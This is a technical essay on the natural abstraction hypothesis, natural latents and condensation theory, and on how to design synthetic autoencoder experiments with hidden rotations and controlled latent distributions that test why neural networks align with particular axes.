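Networks trained separately often learn similar representations. One explanation, the natural abstraction hypothesis, is that the world itself favors certain concepts. According to LessWrong's *Natural Abstraction*, a low-dimensional summary of a system carries most of the information about it that is relevant far away, and a wide variety of cognitive architectures will learn to use roughly the same summaries. Synthetic worlds can test such claims because the experimenter knows the right answer, but a test is useful only if rival explanations predict different results in the same world.

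### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, turn part of the hypothesis into a theorem. Two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two observables, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different latent variables. A latent variable Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ, so Λ accounts for everything they share.
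- Redundancy: X₁ alone determines Λ, and so does X₂ alone.

Temperature is an example. We can determine the temperature of a gas at equilibrium from any sizeable chunk of it, and once we know the temperature, the molecules in two distant chunks are almost independent.

The main theorem is that any latent variable M that mediates determines any latent variable R that is redundant. In the exact case, X₁ and X₂ are independent given M. R is a function of each of them, so R must be independent of itself given M. Only a constant is independent of itself, so the value of M fixes the value of R.

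If Alice's latent variable is natural, it is therefore a function of any mediator that Bob might use. Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse. X₁ and X₂ each trivially mediate between the two observables, so Bob could use either as his latent variable. Alice can guarantee a translation from both only if each observable determines her latent variable, which is the redundancy condition. Two natural latents over the same observables determine each other, so a natural latent is unique up to isomorphism (an invertible relabelling of its values).

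The theorem holds approximately when its conditions do. If mediation fails by ε bits and redundancy by δ bits, the uncertainty about R given M is at most ε + 2δ bits. In one example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and notes whether each batch has more heads or tails. Knowing the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first, so knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits.

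### What the theorem leaves open in a Gaussian world

Let z contain eight independent Gaussian variables. Suppose X₁ and X₂ each contain eight mixtures of all these variables, from which one can solve for z, plus private noise in separate numbers. Then z is an exact natural latent, and so are Qz for any rotation Q and any invertible nonlinear distortion of z. The theory determines what information Alice and Bob share, but not which axes they use to represent it. This is a weaker guarantee than linear identifiability.

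The same limit applies inside a network. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* considers a researcher who finds activations that mediate between two parts of the data. Those activations must encode Alice's natural latent, possibly along with other information, but the theorem doesn't require the latent to be encoded in a single neuron or even a single direction.

The theory of natural latents can pick out one planted variable when the observations fall into separate groups. Suppose X₁ and X₂ each record z₁ with their own noise, while X₃ and X₄ do the same for z₂. Then z₁ is a natural latent over X₁ and X₂, but the blend z₁ + z₂ is not, because X₁ doesn't determine it. However, z₁³ would serve as well as z₁.

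The natural latent depends on how we group the observables. If we compare the pair (X₁, X₃) with the pair (X₂, X₄), it is (z₁, z₂) as a whole, again without axes. If we take all four observables separately, no natural latent exists. X₁ and X₃ are independent, so anything they each determine on their own must be constant, and a constant can't explain what X₁ and X₂ share. Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice and Bob agree on the division into observables. The axes come from that division, much as DSReg takes them from dependency footprints, the sets of observed variables that each latent variable affects.

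Sensor noise can rule out an exact natural latent. An earlier online post, also titled *Natural Latents*, points out that if the joint distribution is zero nowhere, a natural latent exists only when the observables are independent. Two noisy Gaussian readings of z₁ are dependent, so they have no exact natural latent. The post uses a weaker form of redundancy, under which the second reading should add nothing about Λ once we know the first. z₁ itself fails this condition. A short calculation shows that the second reading adds half a bit about z₁, however small the noise, because averaging two equally good readings halves the error variance. Blurring z₁ with fresh noise of the same size gives a latent variable that fails each condition by 0.21 bits. This is a reasonable approximation when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01, since the two readings then share 6.1 bits. An experimenter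 who wants an exact natural latent should keep the noise in separate numbers instead of adding it to z₁.

### Condensation and description length

Condensation, a theory by Sam Eisenstat, removes the need to choose groups in advance. As *A Summary of Condensation* explains, the theory labels each latent variable with the set of observables it contributes to and merges any variables with the same label. It then scores the model on every subset of observables. The score is the total information in the latent variables that contribute to any observable in the subset, counting for each variable only the information that more widely shared ones don't already provide. This total can't be lower than the information in the subset's observables, and a perfect condensation reaches this minimum for every subset.

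In the world with four observables, z₁ has the label {1, 2} and z₂ has {3, 4}, and the condensation is perfect. Blends of z₁ and z₂ would contribute to all four observables and merge into one latent variable. Anyone who wanted only X₁ would then also have to retrieve information about z₂. With dense mixing, all the planted variables have the same label and merge, so condensation finds no axes either. The summary also shows that the agreement theorem for natural latents is a special case of the one for condensation.

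Perfect condensation requires that each observable in a latent variable's set determine that latent variable. *Research Directions in Condensation* gives a looser version and illustrates it with dice of unknown bias, where each observation could be the sum of two dice. A die's bias can be inferred from many sums but not from a single one. No two dice can contribute to nearly the same observations. This is stricter than DSReg's condition, which only requires two latent variables' sets to differ by one observed variable.

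The essay *Condensation* contrasts the theory with pure compression because the shortest program that outputs a dataset may be incomprehensible. A preference for short descriptions therefore favors separate variables only if the description has parts. Elmoznino et al. (2025), in *Towards a Formal Theory of Representational Compositionality*, include this condition in their definition of a compositional representation, which must be both expressive and describable as a simple function of parts.

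One concrete prediction comes from a code that first describes the mixing map and then encodes each latent coordinate separately. The next table gives the coordinates' entropies in bits for two latent variables of variance one. Only the differences matter, because the totals depend on the code's precision.

| Latent variables | Bits per coordinate, planted axes | Bits per coordinate, 45° blend | Extra bits per observation |
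|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1.79 | 2.01 | 0.44 |
| Laplace | 1.94 | 2.01 | 0.14 |
| Gaussian | 2.05 | 2.05 | 0 |

The mixing map can also make the code shorter when it uses the planted axes. If each of eight latent variables affects its own four observed numbers, the map has 32 nonzero weights in those axes, but 256 after a generic rotation of the latent variables. At 16 bits per weight, the planted axes save 3,584 bits, minus about 135 bits to record which weights are nonzero. This saving applies once, while the savings in the table apply to every observation.

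### What each account predicts

The worlds in the next table each have eight independent latent variables z, each with variance one, and 32 observed numbers x = Bz. The columns of B are perpendicular and have length one, so every latent variable has an effect of the same size. With dense mixing, B is otherwise random. With distinct footprints, each latent variable affects its own four observed numbers, with a weight of ½ on each. A sparse non-negative variable is zero most of the time and otherwise drawn from an exponential distribution, and its mean is subtracted before mixing.

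| World | Distribution (linear ICA) | Natural latents | Two-part code | Penalty on absolute activity | Non-negative neurons with energy cost | Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, dense | Chance | Information only | Chance | Chance | Chance | Chance |
| Gaussian, distinct footprints | Chance | Separate variables | Axes | Chance | Chance | Possible |
| Uniform, dense | Axes | Information only | Axes | Blends | Axes | Possible |
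| Signed Laplace, dense | Axes | Information only | Axes | Axes | Blends | Possible |
| Sparse non-negative, dense | Axes | Information only | Axes | Axes | Axes | Possible |

The entries in the two penalty columns assume linear neurons and follow from the calculations and the convex-hull condition in the section on activation functions. The entry for Adam is "possible" because Adam singles out the neurons' axes but not the planted directions. Unlike the other explanations, the Adam explanation predicts that alignment should change when the optimizer runs in randomly rotated coordinates, as in OrthoAdam.

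The middle rows are the most informative. In the Gaussian world with distinct footprints, only accounts that use the observed coordinates predict separate variables. In the uniform world, the penalty on absolute activity and the energy cost lead to opposite predictions, and both predictions reverse with signed Laplace variables. The sparse non-negative world is the least useful for choosing between accounts, because almost all of them predict alignment there.

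A perfectly even blend of eight variables has a mean correlation coefficient (MCC) of 1/√8, or about 0.35, while a random rotation, the chance baseline, has an MCC of about 0.6. Blending and chance are therefore different predictions, and a score clearly below chance would support an account that favors mixing.

### A world with two sets of axes

The accounts conflict most directly if the distribution and the mixing map have different axes. Take two uniform variables z, rotate them by 30 degrees to get v, and let v₁ affect four observed numbers and v₂ another four. The angle at which a trained network's neurons settle then shows which influence prevailed:

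| Angle from z | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| 0° | The distribution or an energy cost |
| 30° | Footprints, or natural latents over each group |
| 45° | A penalty on absolute activity |

The two-part code predicts that neurons will switch from the v axes to the z axes as the amount of data grows. Coding v₁ and v₂ separately takes an extra 0.42 bits per observation, because the rotated variables depend on each other, but their map needs eight weights instead of 16. At 16 bits per weight, v gives the shorter description for fewer than about 270 observations, and z does for more. The switching point depends on the coding language, and would fall to about 40 observations in a language that can describe the map as a rotation followed by a sparse map. None of the other accounts in the table predicts this switch.

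### Running the experiment

An autoencoder with 32 inputs, eight hidden neurons and 32 outputs is large enough. Giving it exactly eight neurons rules out the paired neurons that can carry any rotation at the same energy cost. The experimenter varies five factors separately:

| Factor | Settings |
|---|---|
| Latent distribution | Gaussian, uniform, signed Laplace, sparse non-negative |
| Mixing map | Dense, distinct footprints |
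| Activation function | Linear, ReLU, ReLU along randomly rotated directions |
| Optimizer | Gradient descent, Adam, OrthoAdam |
| Penalty | None, absolute activity, squared activity and squared weights, absolute weights |

This gives 288 combinations, or cells, and 5,760 small networks at 20 seeds per cell. Every seed needs new data, new initial weights and a new hidden rotation R between the latent variables and the mixing map, so that x = BRz. The experimenter scores each network against both z and v = Rz. In the Gaussian cells, alignment with z must stay at chance, for the reason given with the hidden-rotation control. In the other cells, alignment with z suggests that the network's axes come from the distribution, and alignment with v suggests that they come from the mixing map or the observed coordinates.

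Chance levels come from scoring the same network against many randomly rotated copies of z. With 288 cells, about 14 would pass a 5% significance test by luck, so the experimenter should rerun any surprising cell with a second set of seeds. The experimenter should also report linear R², because a network that has lost some of the variables can't have a high MCC.

A dense map is the footprint map followed by a rotation of the 32 observed numbers. This rotation doesn't change the distribution of results for a fully connected autoencoder with Gaussian initial weights, trained by gradient descent on squared error, even with the two activity penalties. A difference between the distributions for the two maps would therefore indicate a bug. Only a learner that treats the observed coordinates as special, such as one with a penalty on absolute weights, can use the footprints.

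The natural abstraction hypothesis needs a further test, because it concerns which information networks keep. Suppose a network has one hidden neuron and its data come from two latent variables of equal variance. One affects four observed numbers with a weight of ½ each, and the other affects a single number with a weight of 1. Keeping either variable reduces ordinary reconstruction error equally, since each accounts for the same total variance. Wentworth and Lorell's argument for convergence concerns systems that predict some observables from others through a limited channel. Such a system should keep the shared variable, because the other one doesn't help predict any other number. If plain autoencoders keep arbitrary blends of the two, as symmetry implies for gradient descent, then which learners belong to the hypothesis's "wide variety" depends on what they are trained to do.

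These results would count against each account, understood as a claim about what training does:

| Account | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| Distribution | Uniform and Laplace cells stay at chance, although linear ICA finds the axes in the same representations |
| Natural latents | Networks that predict observables from one another through a narrow layer keep private noise and lose the shared variable |
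| Two-part code | Gaussian cells with footprints stay at chance even with a penalty on absolute weights, or more data never moves the neurons from v to z |
| Penalty on absolute activity | Adding it moves uniform variables towards the planted axes |
| Energy cost | Adding it to non-negative linear codes moves signed Laplace variables towards the planted axes |
| Optimizer geometry | Adam and OrthoAdam produce the same alignment |

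None of these outcomes would refute a theorem, because a network can ignore information that the data contain.

### Confounds and leaks

The most common confound in toy models is feeding z directly into the network, which exposes the axes to Adam or a weight penalty. Rendering can also expose them, though less visibly, if a graphics program gives each latent variable its own region of the image. The variables then affect different pixels, even though the world looks symmetric in z.

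When variables have unequal variances, variational autoencoders (VAEs) can align with their axes even if the variables are Gaussian. *On Color Alignment in VAE Latent Spaces and Its Applications* (2026) finds a likely case in natural images. VAEs from different model families share a colour subspace aligned with one axis for brightness and two for opposing colours, as image statistics would predict. These axes also look meaningful to people, so the result doesn't show whether meaning or variance explains the alignment.

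Labels can also define axes. Training a classifier to report whether z₁ is positive encourages it to represent z₁ separately, whatever the distribution of z. In a symmetric control, the labels must therefore depend on z only through something like its length, or through directions drawn at random for each seed.

If a Gaussian cell with dense mixing and no labels shows alignment with z across many seeds, there is a flaw in the data or the scoring. Clipping each variable at three standard deviations or rounding it to a grid before the rotation could cause this, because either step gives the cloud corners or rows that mark the axes. The same thing happens when a renderer accepts only a few settings per factor, as in 3DShapes. The scoring is flawed if, for instance, the experimenter keeps the seed with the highest MCC and compares it with the average random rotation. An effect in this cell is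 therefore a reason to check the code before interpreting any other cell.

### What alignment shows about simplicity

In the Gaussian cell with dense mixing, a description in rotated latent variables is on average exactly as simple as one in the original variables. Alignment in this cell therefore cannot be evidence that networks prefer simple explanations, and a score at chance is not evidence against a simplicity bias.

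A simplicity bias can show only if the mixing map or the task is simpler in some axes than in others, and only if the learner's measure of simplicity is sensitive to the difference. With Gaussian latent variables, footprints and a hidden rotation, the score against v minus the score against z measures this bias. Comparing penalties shows what kind of simplicity is involved. If the network aligns with v only under a penalty on absolute weights, the bias toward sparse maps comes from the penalty the experimenter added. If it also aligns with v under Adam with no penalty, training itself has a bias that depends on the observed coordinates.

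Footprints aren't the only way for a map to be simpler in some axes. Brady, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Asymmetry*, propose that parts of the same concept interact in more complex ways than parts of different concepts, and they express this through higher derivatives of the map from concepts to data. For example, let every observed number be a sum f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂), with different functions for different numbers. The footprints of z₁ and z₂ are identical, so DSReg can't separate them. But the mixed second derivative with respect to z₁ and z₂ is zero, while for a 45 degree blend it is

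½ · (f₂″(z₂) − f₁″(z₁)).

This vanishes everywhere only if both functions are quadratic with the same curvature. Adding such a map to the experiment would test whether networks detect simplicity that does not show up in any count of nonzero weights.

Tasks can play the same role with discrete variables. If z₁ and z₂ are independent and equally likely to be 1 or −1, then so are z₁ and the product z₁z₂. Both descriptions give the same distribution, but a task that depends on z₂ alone is simpler in the original one. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (Zhang et al., 2025) analyses Boolean tasks of this general type. It proves that networks can recover the latent variables under mild assumptions, even when the tasks are complicated functions of them, but that recovery is sensitive to the architecture. A simplicity bias therefore depends on both the learner and the set of tasks.

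### The nearest existing experiments

Zhou and Klindt come closest. In their main experiment, alignment appeared only when the variables were sparse and non-negative and the network used a ReLU. The last row of the predictions table shows why this result can't establish what caused the alignment. They also didn't vary the optimizer, and their theorem about single neurons doesn't cover signed Laplace variables.

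They also tested convergence in real systems by checking whether neurons with higher interpretability scores have closer matches in other systems. The correlation was positive for all 12 directed comparisons among four vision networks and weaker among language models. Between two macaques it was 0.16 in one direction and 0.14 in the other, neither statistically significant. Every account that predicts alignment also predicts this convergence, so the evidence can't distinguish between those accounts.

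Klindt and colleagues scored only linear recovery in their sweep of latent distributions. Rescoring those networks with MCC against rotated copies of z would take little work and would cover part of the first factor. Zheng and colleagues varied the footprints systematically, but only to test the rotation they applied after training.

*Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions* changed only the symmetry of the activation function and found that this determines whether representations become approximately discrete. The evidence is mainly visual, and the paper leaves statistical measures to later work. *Convergent World Representations* (2026) builds a synthetic framework in which the world, the data and the model vary independently. It studies the geometry of representations and how they adapt during fine-tuning, but the framework could presumably include a symmetric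 world.

The nearest thing to a rotation control is in *A Factorized Low-Rank RNN Framework for Uncovering Independent Neural Latent Dynamics* (2025), which fits recurrent networks to motor cortex activity during movements in eight directions. It compares the learned groups of latent variables with movement coordinates rotated by 0 to 90 degrees. The scores would be the same at every angle if the latent variables were symmetric. The factorized model consistently scored higher for particular axes, while models without factorization gave flatter and more erratic curves. The paper suggests that the motor cortex over-represents some directions. However, eight evenly spaced directions are symmetric only under turns of 45 degrees, so the cleanest comparison is between scores 45 degrees apart. The true latent variables are also unknown. Running the same analysis on activity simulated from a known,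 randomly rotated pair of Gaussian variables would show how much of the difference between axes the method itself can create.
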